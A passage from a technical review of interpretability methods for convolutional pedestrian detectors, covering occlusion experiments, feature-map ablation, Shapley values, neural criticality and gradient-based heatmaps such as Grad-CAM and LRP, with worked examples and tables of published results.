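Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, the outlines of an object's parts, and that better training can reduce this dependence. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture but keep 27.6% and 61.8% of their accuracy under fine shuffling.

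The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' own measures, fine shuffling left about 18% of the shape information, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. Some of the gap between 27.6% and 79.5% may reflect this difference. Shuffling also has the same problem as a grey mask, since a 6 × 6 grid adds ten straight lines to the image. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge such artefacts. They add that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, so the better-trained networks may have performed well partly because they were trained on similar images.

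When the experiment was repeated with ResNet-50 networks trained on other kinds of images, networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. What a convolutional network relies on evidently varies with its data and training, so a finding about legs in one pedestrian detector can't replace a test of another detector.

### Covering half of every pedestrian

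None of these experiments involved a detector that draws boxes around people. Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, come closest to the test that the 2019 study lacks. They used KITTI, a set of street images taken from a moving car, and trained three copies of a small version of the detector YOLO. One learned to draw boxes around whole pedestrians, one around just the upper half, and one around just the lower half.

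They then pasted obstacles over the pedestrians in the test images. Either a cardboard box covered the upper half of the body, as if the person were carrying it, or a brick wall covered everything from the waist down. Their main measure was average precision, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of people the detector finds, over all confidence thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1.

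| Network | No obstacle | Box over upper half | Wall over lower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 0.874 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| Upper half | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.823 |
| Lower half | 0.845 | 0.787 | 0.638 |

The whole-body network lost 0.083 when the box covered the upper half and 0.057 when the wall covered the legs. The gap was wider in how often the network's confidence collapsed, which happened in 8.3% of the images with boxes but only 1.0% of those with walls (about 26 and 3 of the 314 test images with pedestrians). Henriksson and colleagues conclude that the upper body is considerably more important for detection. This counts against a general reliance on legs, at least in this network.

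The obstacles themselves caused some of the drop in performance. The lower-half network fell from 0.845 to 0.787 when the box covered the upper body, although the box hid nothing that this network had to find. The wall likewise lowered the upper-half network's score by 0.029. If the presence of each obstacle lowered the whole-body network's score by the same amount as it lowered the half-body network's, then hiding the upper half lowered it by a further 0.083 − 0.058 = 0.025, and hiding the lower half by a further 0.057 − 0.029 = 0.028. On this estimate, the two halves are about equally important.

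The estimate is crude, because the lower-half network may have learned to find legs partly from the torso above them. Average confidence also supports the researchers' conclusion much better. The box reduced it by 0.140 in the whole-body network but by only 0.035 in the lower-half network. The wall reduced it by 0.034 in the whole-body network and by at least as much in the upper-half network.

Two further results call for caution. Converting the images to grey, with no obstacle, lowered the whole-body network's score to 0.814, slightly below its score when the wall hid the legs. When the researchers combined grey images with the cardboard box, the upper-half network scored 0.768, far above its 0.584 with the box in colour. Yet its average confidence fell from 0.532 to 0.403, and it is hard to see how both changes can be right.

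The design also confounds which half of the body is covered with the type of obstacle covering it. A cardboard box may disturb the detector more than a brick wall does, whichever half it covers. Pasting the wall over the upper half and the box over the legs would have separated the two effects.

### Joints hidden in ordinary photographs

Khoshkdahan and colleagues used street photographs from the EuroCity Persons data set, without adding artificial obstacles. Annotators had marked 17 joints and facial points on the pedestrians and noted which were hidden. The averages reported earlier, which were highest for hips, knees and ankles, combine eight very different detectors. The table shows how many percentage points the miss rate rose when the named joint on the left side (or the nose) was hidden, at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

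| | Cascade R-CNN | YOLOv12-S, general | YOLOv12-S, fine-tuned on pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate for all pedestrians | 5.6% | 19.8% | 22.9% |
| Ankle | 6.4 | 32.7 | 20.9 |
| Hip | 5.7 | 25.8 | 16.4 |
| Shoulder | 5.2 | 14.7 | 12.7 |
| Wrist | 3.5 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Nose | 2.5 | 5.6 | 3.7 |

A hidden ankle was hardly worse than a hidden shoulder for Cascade R-CNN, but more than twice as bad for the general version of YOLOv12-S. Further training on pedestrian images cut YOLOv12-S's ankle gap from 32.7 points to 20.9, even though the detector missed slightly more people overall at this threshold. The architecture and test photographs were the same, so training must account for a good part of the gap.

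The reason may have more to do with how boxes are drawn than with legs. The general version was trained on COCO, where a box encloses only the visible part of an object. EuroCity boxes cover the whole body, as do those of CityPersons, which Khoshkdahan and colleagues used for the further training. A detector trained on COCO could therefore fail the overlap test by drawing a box around only the visible half of someone behind a parked car. Evaluators would have to count such boxes separately to find out how often this happened.

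The evidence is observational, so the setting may also contribute to the pattern. Hidden ankles tend to occur around parked cars and in crowds, and in a crowd a detector may discard one person's box because it overlaps with a neighbour's. Size is a less likely explanation, because the pattern also held among people taller than 110 pixels.

Detection also depends on how much of the body is hidden. In *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) tested seven detectors on 820 pedestrians, from fully visible to 99% hidden. The detectors generally found markedly fewer people once more than half of the body was hidden, though RetinaNet's decline began at about 30%. Performance fell as more of the body was hidden, whether or not the head was visible. An obstacle that hides someone's ankles and knees usually covers a much larger area than one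 that hides a nose, which may partly explain why hiding the legs has a bigger effect.

The figures for the face are also misleading because Khoshkdahan and colleagues count a point as hidden even if the person's own body hides it. When someone walks away from the camera, their nose and eyes are hidden but their head is visible, and the detectors missed people seen from behind less often than people seen from the front. The small increase for the nose is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an obstacle covered the whole head.

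Another of their findings supports a role for legs without depending on hidden joints. The detectors' miss rate was, on average, 6.8 points higher for people whose legs were straight and close together than for people with bent or spread legs. A walking person's legs have a distinctive shape, and the detectors may well use it. Other differences between standing and walking people, such as where they tend to be in the street, could also contribute.

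### Which maps would carry a reliance on legs

The results from ordinary photographs are consistent with many detectors relying on legs, but they have several other possible explanations. In the more direct comparison, with pasted obstacles, the legs mattered less than the upper body. None of these studies tested the detector from the 2019 experiment, so we still don't know whether it misses more people when their legs are hidden.

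Even a clear answer would not identify the feature maps responsible. A mask over the legs changes hundreds of maps at once but produces only one change in the score. That change is roughly the sum, over all maps, of each map's influence times its response. An analyst who records every response therefore has one equation with as many unknown influences as there are maps, which is 384 for a block like fire6 in SqueezeNet.

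More masks provide more equations, but the extra equations may add no information. Suppose that covering both legs lowers map A by 4, map B by 2 and the score by 2, and that covering one leg lowers them by 2, 1 and 1. Map A could account for the whole effect with an influence of 0.5 per unit, map B could account for it with an influence of 1, or they could share it with influences of 0.25 and 0.5. All three explanations fit both results, and another mask that lowers the two maps in the same proportion cannot distinguish them. To do so, the analyst has to change one map while keeping the other fixed.

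## Experiments that switch feature maps off

Ablation does this by switching off or replacing one map and running the later layers again. For a pedestrian detector, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the detector on a set of test images and store its boxes and confidence scores.
2. Choose a map, such as channel 72 of fire6, and a replacement for its values.
3. Run the detector again on the same images, and insert the replacement each time the network computes that map.
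4. Note which people the detector now misses, which it newly finds, and how many false detections it makes.
5. Repeat this with other maps from the same layer, so that there is something to compare the result with.

Step 4 compares results person by person because the miss rate can barely change even when many individual detections do. Suppose the detector misses 100 of 1,000 people before the ablation and 110 after it. It may now miss 10 people it used to detect, or it may miss 60 people it used to detect and detect 50 it used to miss.

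Most of the studies below used classifiers and compared accuracy instead. They often use the words "unit" or "neuron", which in a convolutional network usually mean a whole feature map or the filter that produces it.

### What to put in place of the map

Experiments usually switch a feature map off by replacing its values with zero. After rectification, a map is zero wherever its feature is absent, so this tests what the network loses when the map never detects its feature.

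In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) instead fixed each ablated filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images. This removes the map's information about the image but preserves the average signal that reaches the next layer.

An analyst can also replace the map's values with its values from another image. For a question about legs, the best choice is a copy of the same photograph with the legs covered. The resulting change in the score shows how much of the effect of covering the legs passes through this one map.

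The three can give different results. For example, the earlier detector computes score = 0.9 × legs + 0.1 × torso. The leg map is at 5 and the torso map is at 4, and covering the legs lowers the leg map to 0.5. Suppose the leg map averages 1 over the whole data set, and both maps are at 0 on an empty road.

| Replacement for the leg map | Score, person in view | Score, empty road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 0 |
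| Zero | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average (1) | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Value with legs covered (0.5) | 0.85 | (not applicable) |

The average raises the score of the empty road, so it could produce false detections unrelated to how the detector normally uses the map.

Every replacement can also put the network into a state that never occurs in use. No real photograph produces a leg map with the same small positive value at every position. A map of zeros is more natural on its own, but the other maps may still show a complete walking person, a combination the later layers may never have received in training. Values from a different street scene are realistic on their own, but the person in that scene may be in a different position from the person in the other maps.

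Neither zero nor the average is always the less damaging replacement. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that the average did more damage than zero, so they used zero. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, also used zero, but in a few cases the average left their networks slightly more robust. A finding is more convincing if it holds under both replacements.

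Setting a filter's weights and bias to zero, as some researchers do, may not switch off its map. Many networks then apply batch normalisation, which subtracts the map's usual average, divides by its usual spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. If the usual average is −2 and the spread is 1, a map of zeros becomes a map of twos (ignoring the scale and offset). To switch off a map in such a network, the analyst has to set it to zero after batch normalisation.

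### Selective maps and important maps

Burton and colleagues chose maps that were active over legs. Morcos and colleagues used classifiers to test a version of the assumption that a map with such a clear preference matters to the output.

They measured each map's class selectivity:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (highest class average + average over the other classes).

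A map whose activation averages 3 on pictures of dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A map active for only one class has a selectivity of 1. The researchers then switched off units one at a time and recorded the change in the test loss, a measure of error. They used a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet.

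A feature map's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it caused. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where removing more selective maps tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that a map's importance should be judged by accuracy on individual classes rather than overall accuracy. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18, two standard classifiers, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One map in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for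 youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a map for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

The two results are consistent because overall accuracy is an average over all classes. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers it by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective maps matter little to overall accuracy, but found that switching them off causes larger losses in the most affected class.

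However, the largest of 365 losses is partly due to chance. Suppose removing a map changed the outcome at random for 5% of the images, as often for better as for worse. With 200 test images per class, the change in a class's accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, but the largest loss among the 365 classes would be around 4 or 5 points. The published effects are well above this, with more than half of the maps in the fifth layer causing a loss of over 10 points in at least one class. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 test images for each, chance alone could produce a largest loss of about 10 points, so single-class losses are less reliable there.

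Bau and colleagues take a view similar to Zhou and colleagues' in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They conclude that units show how a scene classifier breaks down the recognition of each kind of scene into visual concepts that matter for that scene. They add that their method depends on interpretable units emerging during training.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is more sceptical. It puts the average loss in class performance after removing units at about 8%, treats the 50% loss as an extreme case, and infers that removing all 37 "airplane" units from a ResNet would probably do little harm to its recognition of airplanes. That inference is doubtful, because the effect of removing units together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. When Zhou and colleagues removed the most damaging maps for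 a class one after another, accuracy for that class fell by about 28% on average after five maps and by more than 40% after ten. Removing ten random maps made almost no difference. But they chose the maps for the damage their removal did, whereas the airplane units were chosen for what they respond to, so the effect of removing all 37 would have to be tested directly.

Zhou and colleagues' work shows why a pedestrian detector's results should be broken down by situation. Removing a feature map that responds to legs might barely change the overall miss rate but cause many misses among, say, people whose head and shoulders are in deep shadow.

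### Comparing maps from different layers

Selectivity may also look unimportant because researchers analyze maps from different layers together. Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks on three small image collections, up to 50 networks per setting, and removed growing numbers of units in order of selectivity. When they ranked all of a network's units together, selectivity did not indicate importance. But within single layers of the networks that used rectification, more selective units tended to matter more.

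Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. Two units in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more selective unit matters more within each layer, but the relation between selectivity and importance appears negative across all four units. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Amjad and colleagues found that selectivity generally rises towards the later layers, which they think also contain more redundancy.

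An ablation study of the leg maps should therefore compare each one only with maps from its own layer.

Even a careful ablation shows only whether a trained network uses a map, not whether it had to learn such a map. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), therefore added a term to the training objective that controls how class-selective the units become. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) takes the results to mean that networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes impairs them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) qualifies this with evidence that selectivity is important for learning in the early epochs (passes through the training data).

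These experiments concern selectivity for classes, whereas legs are only a feature of a class. Morcos and colleagues suggest that their results may extend to features, but they didn't test this. Leavitt and Morcos describe some evidence against it, a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units that strongly preferred edges of a certain orientation harmed accuracy more than removing units with a weak preference. Class selectivity has been a poor guide to a unit's importance, which is a reason to test the leg maps but not to assume that they are unimportant.

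### When removal improves a result

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, show how uneven the effects can be. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and reached 94.6% accuracy. They then removed the units of the first layer one at a time:

| Unit removed | Loss in overall accuracy | Effect on single digits |
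|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | losses of more than 80 points for 1, 4, 7 and 9 |
| 3 | 25.4 points | 5 improves by 5.7% |
| 19 | 11.6 points | mostly affects 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | little effect |

These losses are much larger than those in big convolutional networks, which is unsurprising in a layer of 20 units. Meyes and colleagues suggest that results for the digit 5 improved because the trained network had been getting a few fives wrong in exchange for getting many other digits right. They ask whether removing selected connections could raise a network's performance above what training reached.

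A less hopeful explanation is that unit 3 normally supports other digits, so the network answers "5" more often without it. This gets more fives right and more of the other digits wrong, but accuracy for the digit 5 counts only pictures of fives, so it misses the added errors. A network that always answered "5" would score 100% on this measure.

The same can happen in a detector. Suppose a feature map normally lowers the person score over lamp posts. Switching it off would reduce the miss rate, because the score of every borderline person would rise too, but the detector would also put boxes around lamp posts. An ablation that reduces misses is an improvement only if it doesn't increase false detections.

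### Maps that can replace each other

Removing maps one at a time doesn't reveal a map's importance when another map can replace it. Suppose the score is again the larger of two maps, max(A, B), but both are now 4. Setting either one to zero leaves the score at 4, so two single ablations would suggest that neither map matters, yet removing both lowers the score to 0.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is one way to divide the credit. The analyst removes the maps one at a time, records how much the score drops at each step, and averages each map's drop over all possible orders. Removing whichever of A and B goes first lowers the score by 0, and removing the other then lowers it by 4. Each map's share is therefore (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and the shares add up to the full score of 4.

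The Shapley value has a drawback for safety work, which becomes clear if the score is the smaller of the two maps instead:

| | Score = max(A, B) | Score = min(A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both maps at 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A removed | 4 | 0 |
| B removed | 4 | 0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley share of each | 2 | 2 |

Suppose map A responds to legs and map B to torsos. The first detector still finds a person whose legs are hidden, and the second does not. An engineer is looking for this difference, but the Shapley shares are the same for both detectors. The shares show how much a map contributes on average, so they have to be used together with single and joint ablations.

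Comparing the joint loss with the sum of the single losses distinguishes the two cases. In the first detector, the joint loss is 4, which is more than the sum of 0. In the second, the joint loss is less than the sum of 8. Meyes and colleagues found the first pattern in their digit network, where removing pairs of units did more damage than the two single removals combined, and took it as a sign of redundancy.

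Redundancy may also result from how a network is trained. Dropout, a common technique, switches off random units during training. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could copy the same information into just enough units to keep working at the dropout rate it was trained with.

Large networks can also compensate for lost maps with further training. Meyes and colleagues removed up to 80% of the filters from one convolutional layer of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, and a single round of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. So even if a network currently depends on a map, it may be able to learn to do the task without it.

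Testing every pair of maps takes a lot of computation. The 2,304 maps in blocks fire5 to fire9 of SqueezeNet form about 2.65 million pairs, and each pair would require a run over all the test images. An exhaustive test is feasible for the seven probable leg maps, which have only 2⁷ = 128 combinations of on and off and would need about 49,000 network runs on the 383 Munich images. The results would show whether any one map is indispensable, whether some maps can substitute for others, and what the detector loses when all seven are off.

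### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou wanted Shapley values for every filter in a large network. Let *V* be any measure of performance, such as accuracy. The value of filter *i* is

φ*i* = average over all orders of [*V*(filters not yet removed) − *V*(the same filters without *i*)].

This is the only division in which the shares add up to the total and three other conditions hold. A filter that never changes the performance gets zero, two interchangeable filters get equal shares, and if *V* is the sum of two measures, a filter's share is the sum of its shares under each measure.

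The main test network, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters, too many to try in every order. The study therefore sampled random orders and reduced computation in two ways. Once the network's performance had fallen below a threshold, it counted all further losses in that order as zero. It also stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a smaller network, stopping early in this way cut the number of samples from around 100,000 per filter to fewer than 10,000 for most filters.

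The experiment used half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to compute the filters' values and the other half for testing. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Few filters in a large network matter much on their own, but removing the most important ones, about one in a thousand, is enough to destroy most of its accuracy.

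For a detector, the method's most useful property is that *V* can be anything. An engineer could define it as the share of people with hidden legs whom the detector finds, and look for the filters that raise or lower it. The additivity condition also makes Zhou and colleagues' objection precise. A filter that improves detection of one group of people and harms detection of another can have an overall value close to zero, so the engineer should compute the values for each group before adding them up.

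Ghorbani and Zou applied this idea to a face-recognition model whose predictions were biased against Black women. They report that a few filters were responsible for the disparity and that switching them off reduced it without much loss of overall accuracy. They also report finding the filters that make a network most vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. In both cases they present removing the filters as a quick repair that needs no retraining. For the biased model, each group's error rate matters more than the gap between groups, because the gap also shrinks when the better-served group does worse.

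The method doesn't avoid the problem of unfamiliar states. A filter's value is its average effect across networks that are already missing many other filters, and some of those networks behave very differently from the intact one. The test on Inception-v3 confirms that the values are good for finding candidates, but a safety engineer still needs to know each candidate's effect in the detector that will run in the car.

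### Single filters that change the answer

Diviš and Hrúz (2021), in *Neural Criticality*, measured single removals in the intact network. Their model was the analysis of single points of failure in car software, where an engineer asks whether the loss of one component could have fatal consequences. They switched off each filter in turn and gave it a criticality score for each image:

| What happens when the filter is off | Criticality |
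|---|---|
| The class stays correct, but its confidence falls by at least τ | the fall in confidence |
| Another class wins with confidence *q* below 0.5 | 1/(1 − *q*) |
| Another class wins with confidence of 0.5 or more | 2 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The threshold τ sets how large a loss of confidence must be to count. If the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the class stays correct, the criticality is 0.3. If another class wins with a confidence of 0.4, the criticality is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A value above 1 therefore always means a wrong answer. They set τ to zero in all their tests. At that setting, a filter whose removal raises the confidence gets a negative score, and they call it anti-critical.

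One experiment used four ImageNet classifiers and 150 images each of street signs and mountain bikes. Removing a single filter had little effect in VGG16 and ResNet50V2, but it could change the predicted class in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two networks designed for efficiency. Most of these critical filters were in early projection layers, which squeeze the information from many maps into a few.

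This makes sense, because a narrow layer has fewer other maps that could take over a map's role. Layer width may also matter for the 2019 study, because two of the maps in Burton and colleagues' table come from SqueezeNet's narrow squeeze layers. These two are the first leg maps to check for a large individual influence.

These results come from a narrow sample. Diviš and Hrúz included only images that the network classified correctly with a confidence above 0.8, to make sure that the filters responded strongly. This excluded borderline images, where losing a single map is most likely to change the answer. The sample also covered only two classes, and the pattern differed between them, with early layers considerably more critical for street signs.

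Diviš and Hrúz also removed critical filters while the networks processed adversarial images. This generally didn't improve accuracy, although it did for several filters. The result is compatible with Ghorbani and Zou's, because they searched for the filters most responsible for adversarial vulnerability, while Diviš and Hrúz ranked filters by importance on ordinary images.

*Neural Criticality Metric for Object Detection Deep Neural Networks* (Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz, 2022) extends the measure to several object detectors and computes it on the COCO validation images. It reports that removing a single neuron can significantly raise or lower the precision of both the predicted classes and the box positions. Tests on classifiers can't reveal the effect on position. For example, a map may contribute little to the confidence that a person is present but help to place the lower edge of the box.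 Without that map, the box can fail the overlap test, and an analyst who records only confidence scores would miss the failure.

The study covers everyday objects rather than hidden body parts, so we can learn little about legs from it. It does show that the step missing from the 2019 experiment can be done in detectors.

### Ranking channels by a body part

A 2026 preprint comes close to the question about legs, though with a cat's tail. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, traced each channel in the last stage of a classifier back to the input, which produces a rough picture of the image as that channel represents it. For one photograph of a Birman cat, Shu marked the tail by hand and computed, for every channel,

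tail share = squared values of the picture inside the tail region / squared values of the whole picture.

Shu then set more and more channels to zero and recorded the average probability of "Birman" over all the Birman test images. Shu took the order for zeroing the channels from that one photograph and used it for every image.

| Channels removed | Highest tail share first | Random order (average of 50) | Lowest tail share first |
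|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The channels with a high tail share matter more to the prediction, and a channel ranking from a single image also holds for other cats of the breed. When channels are switched off in random order, the classifier still gives the right breed a probability of 0.83 with 70% of them gone.

Shu concludes that channels associated with the tail contribute substantially to the prediction, but the results don't yet establish that the tail itself does. The same channels could be the ones that respond most strongly to this breed, and a ranking based on the head might produce the same curves. Rankings based on several other body parts and on the background would show whether the result is specific to the tail. Covering the tail in the test images would also show whether the same channels lose their activation.

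The test is also narrow, covering one breed, one reference photograph and one hand-drawn region. Shu does not say which of the paper's four networks it used. Still, the design would suit the 2019 detector well, with channels ranked separately for legs, heads and background.

### Active channels and contributing channels

Shu ranked channels by where their content lies in the image, and Burton and colleagues by where the maps are active. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) argue for ranking them by their effect on the output instead. Their method, CODEC, uses gradients to estimate how much each channel adds to or subtracts from the score of the predicted class. It then trains a second, small network to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together.

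They applied it to ResNet-50, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In every layer they examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were, so many active channels contributed little to the network's output.

They then checked the method by ablation. For each class, they found the group of channels most closely associated with it, once from contributions and once from activations, and removed the most prominent channels in the group. When they chose channels by contribution, they needed to remove fewer to destroy recognition of the class. For the black widow spider, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

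Activity and effect differed most in a different kind of network, the vision transformer ViT-B. In its deeper half, removing the channels selected by activation harmed unrelated classes more than the target class. Melander and colleagues conclude that the most active components there diverge from those that drive the classification, and may even work against it. The test was small, with six trials per layer and ten target classes in each, and they didn't report the same reversal in ResNet-50, so the result can't be assumed to hold for a convolutional pedestrian detector.

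The point that does carry over is that a map's activity doesn't show whether the map raises or lowers a class score. After rectification, a map's activation can't be negative, but its contribution can, because later weights may subtract it. A map that is active over legs might support "pedestrian", lower the score of a competing class such as "cyclist", or even lower the pedestrian score. The percentages in the 2019 table would look the same in all three cases, but ablating each map once would distinguish them.

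Searching for such maps takes much less computation with gradients. Melander and colleagues computed the contributions for all 16 blocks of ResNet-50 and all 50,000 images in about 4.1 hours on one graphics processor. The blocks of a standard ResNet-50 output 15,104 channels in total, so removing each in turn for every image would take about 755 million runs of the network.

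## Gradients and heatmaps computed from feature maps

Computing gradients takes only one forward and one backward pass per image. The backward pass computes the gradient for every activation, from the output back to the image, so it estimates the influence of every map in the network at once. The estimate is reliable only for small changes in the activations.

### Maps that matter but have almost no gradient

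Suppose a detector converts its raw score *z* into a confidence with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−*z*), and that *z* = 2 × legs − 2. With the leg map at 5, the raw score is 8 and the confidence is 0.9997. The curve is almost flat there, which is called saturation, so the confidence changes by only about 0.0007 per unit of the leg map. If covering the legs lowers the map to 0.5, extrapolating from the gradient gives a fall in confidence of 0.003, but the actual fall is 0.73, to 0.27.

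The gradient of the raw score avoids the problem here. It is 2 per unit, which correctly predicts a fall from 8 to −1. But saturation can also occur inside the network. Suppose a later layer computes legs − max(0, legs − 3), which caps the leg activation at 3. When the activation is 5, changes in the two terms cancel, so the gradient is zero, yet covering the legs lowers the result from 3 to 0.5.

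Integrated gradients, which researchers usually apply to pixels, deals with this by averaging the gradient over a path between two states and multiplying by the distance between them. The gradient of the capped value is 1 from 0.5 to 3 and 0 from 3 to 5, so the average is 2.5/4.5. Multiplying by the distance of 4.5 gives 2.5, the true loss. The analyst has to choose the starting state, just as they have to choose a replacement value for an ablation.

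### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM combines the gradients and activations of one layer into a heatmap. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, mostly applied it to the last convolutional layer of image classifiers. Let *y* be the raw score of a class and *Z* the number of positions in each map. The method has three steps:

1. Average the gradient over each map: weight *k* = (1/*Z*) × sum over positions of (gradient of *y* at that position of map *k*).
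2. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results, position by position.
3. Set negative sums to zero, so that heatmap = max(0, sum over maps of weight *k* × map *k*).

Take a layer with two maps of 2 × 2 values, one active for legs and one for bicycle wheels, and let *y* be the score for "pedestrian":

```
Leg map   Its gradients     Wheel map   Its gradients
0  1      0.1  0.1          0  0        -0.3  -0.3
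4  2      0.9  0.5          1  4        -0.3  -0.3
```

The leg map's weight is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5)/4 = 0.4, and the wheel map's is −0.3. At the bottom left, the sum is 0.4 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. At the bottom right, it is 0.4 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.4, which becomes zero:

```
Weighted sum     Heatmap
0     0.4        0     0.4
1.3  -0.4        1.3   0
```

Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values to show only what supports the class. As a result, the bottom right of the heatmap looks as empty as the top left, although the wheel there counts strongly against "pedestrian". Someone investigating a missed pedestrian needs the negative values too.

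Averaging the gradients also distorts the heatmap. At the top right, the leg map has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.1, so its estimated contribution is 0.1, but the heatmap has 0.4 there. Unlike detectors, some classifiers average each of their last maps and add up the averages with fixed weights. Averaging the gradients does no harm in these classifiers, because the gradient is the same at every position of a map, and the weighted sums add up exactly to the score.

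Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well heatmaps locate objects. They drew a box around the largest region where the heatmap exceeded 15% of its maximum and compared it with the annotated box. For the VGG-16 classifier's top prediction, the error rate was 56.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with plain pixel gradients. They found that Grad-CAM heatmaps look very similar to those from masking experiments and take far less computation. But a heatmap can cover the right object without showing which parts of the object the network relies on. Grad-CAM heatmaps are also coarse, with 14 × 14 positions for VGG-16, and in the ResNet tests, those from earlier layers were much worse at distinguishing classes.

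### What changes for a detector

Before computing a gradient for a detector, an analyst has to choose a box and then either its class score or one of its four coordinates. The choice matters because a feature map can help place the box without affecting its score.

Averaging the gradient becomes a serious problem in a detector when the score of one box depends on only a small part of each map. If the last layer applies 3 × 3 filters to maps of 27 × 27 values, the score depends on only nine of the 729 positions in each map. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all 729 and applies the resulting weight everywhere. If the box contains a pedestrian, a second pedestrian elsewhere in the image who activates the maps that respond to legs just as strongly will appear just as bright, despite having no effect on the box's score. ODAM, a Grad-CAM variant for detectors, avoids this by keeping a separate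 gradient for each position.

D-RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues (2021), uses masks instead of gradients. It covers random parts of the image, runs the detector, and weights each mask by how well the best box still detected matches a target box in position and class. The heatmap is the weighted average of the masks. D-RISE needs no access to the feature maps, so it can't show which of them are responsible for a detection, and it has the problems with masks described earlier. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) estimates that D-RISE takes minutes per image, compared with seconds for the paper's own gradient-based method.

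A missed person is the hardest case, because the detector reports no box whose score the analyst could trace back. D-RISE can use an annotated box as the target, but with gradients the analyst has to find a candidate among the raw outputs. A detector like SqueezeDet computes a score for every reference box, so a person lost at the confidence threshold still has a score with a gradient. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, so if it never proposed a region around the person, its second stage has no score for that person.

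### Tracing a detection through single channels

Dreyer and colleagues wanted to know which channels a detection depends on and whether those channels represent the object or its surroundings. They point out that an ordinary heatmap often resembles the predicted box, so it adds little to the detector's output.

Their method, L-CRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a score among the activations that produced it. If activation *i* contributes *z*(*ij*) to a sum *z*(*j*) in the next layer, then

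relevance passed from *j* to *i* = *z*(*ij*)/*z*(*j*) × relevance of *j*.

In the detector with score = 0.9 × legs + 0.1 × torso, a leg map at 5 and a torso map at 4 give a score of 4.9. LRP assigns 4.5 of this to the leg map and 0.4 to the torso map. It then divides these amounts among the maps of the previous layer and continues down to the pixels. To explain one detection, the researchers start with the class score of that box and set the scores of all other boxes and classes to zero. To see what one channel contributes, they pass only that channel's relevance on to earlier layers, which produces a heatmap for that channel and box.

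They tested whether relevance picks out influential channels by switching off the most relevant ones first, in 100 random predictions per model. Two of the models were the detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, trained on COCO. A higher number in the table means that the raw score of the box fell more:

| How the channels were ranked | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (LRP-ε rule) | 2.39 | 1.45 |
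| Gradient | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Average activation | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Highest activation | 1.46 | 0.83 |

This evidence from detectors supports the finding of Melander and colleagues that active channels often contribute little. But in one of the two segmentation networks (which assign a class to every pixel), the gradient was a better guide than relevance.

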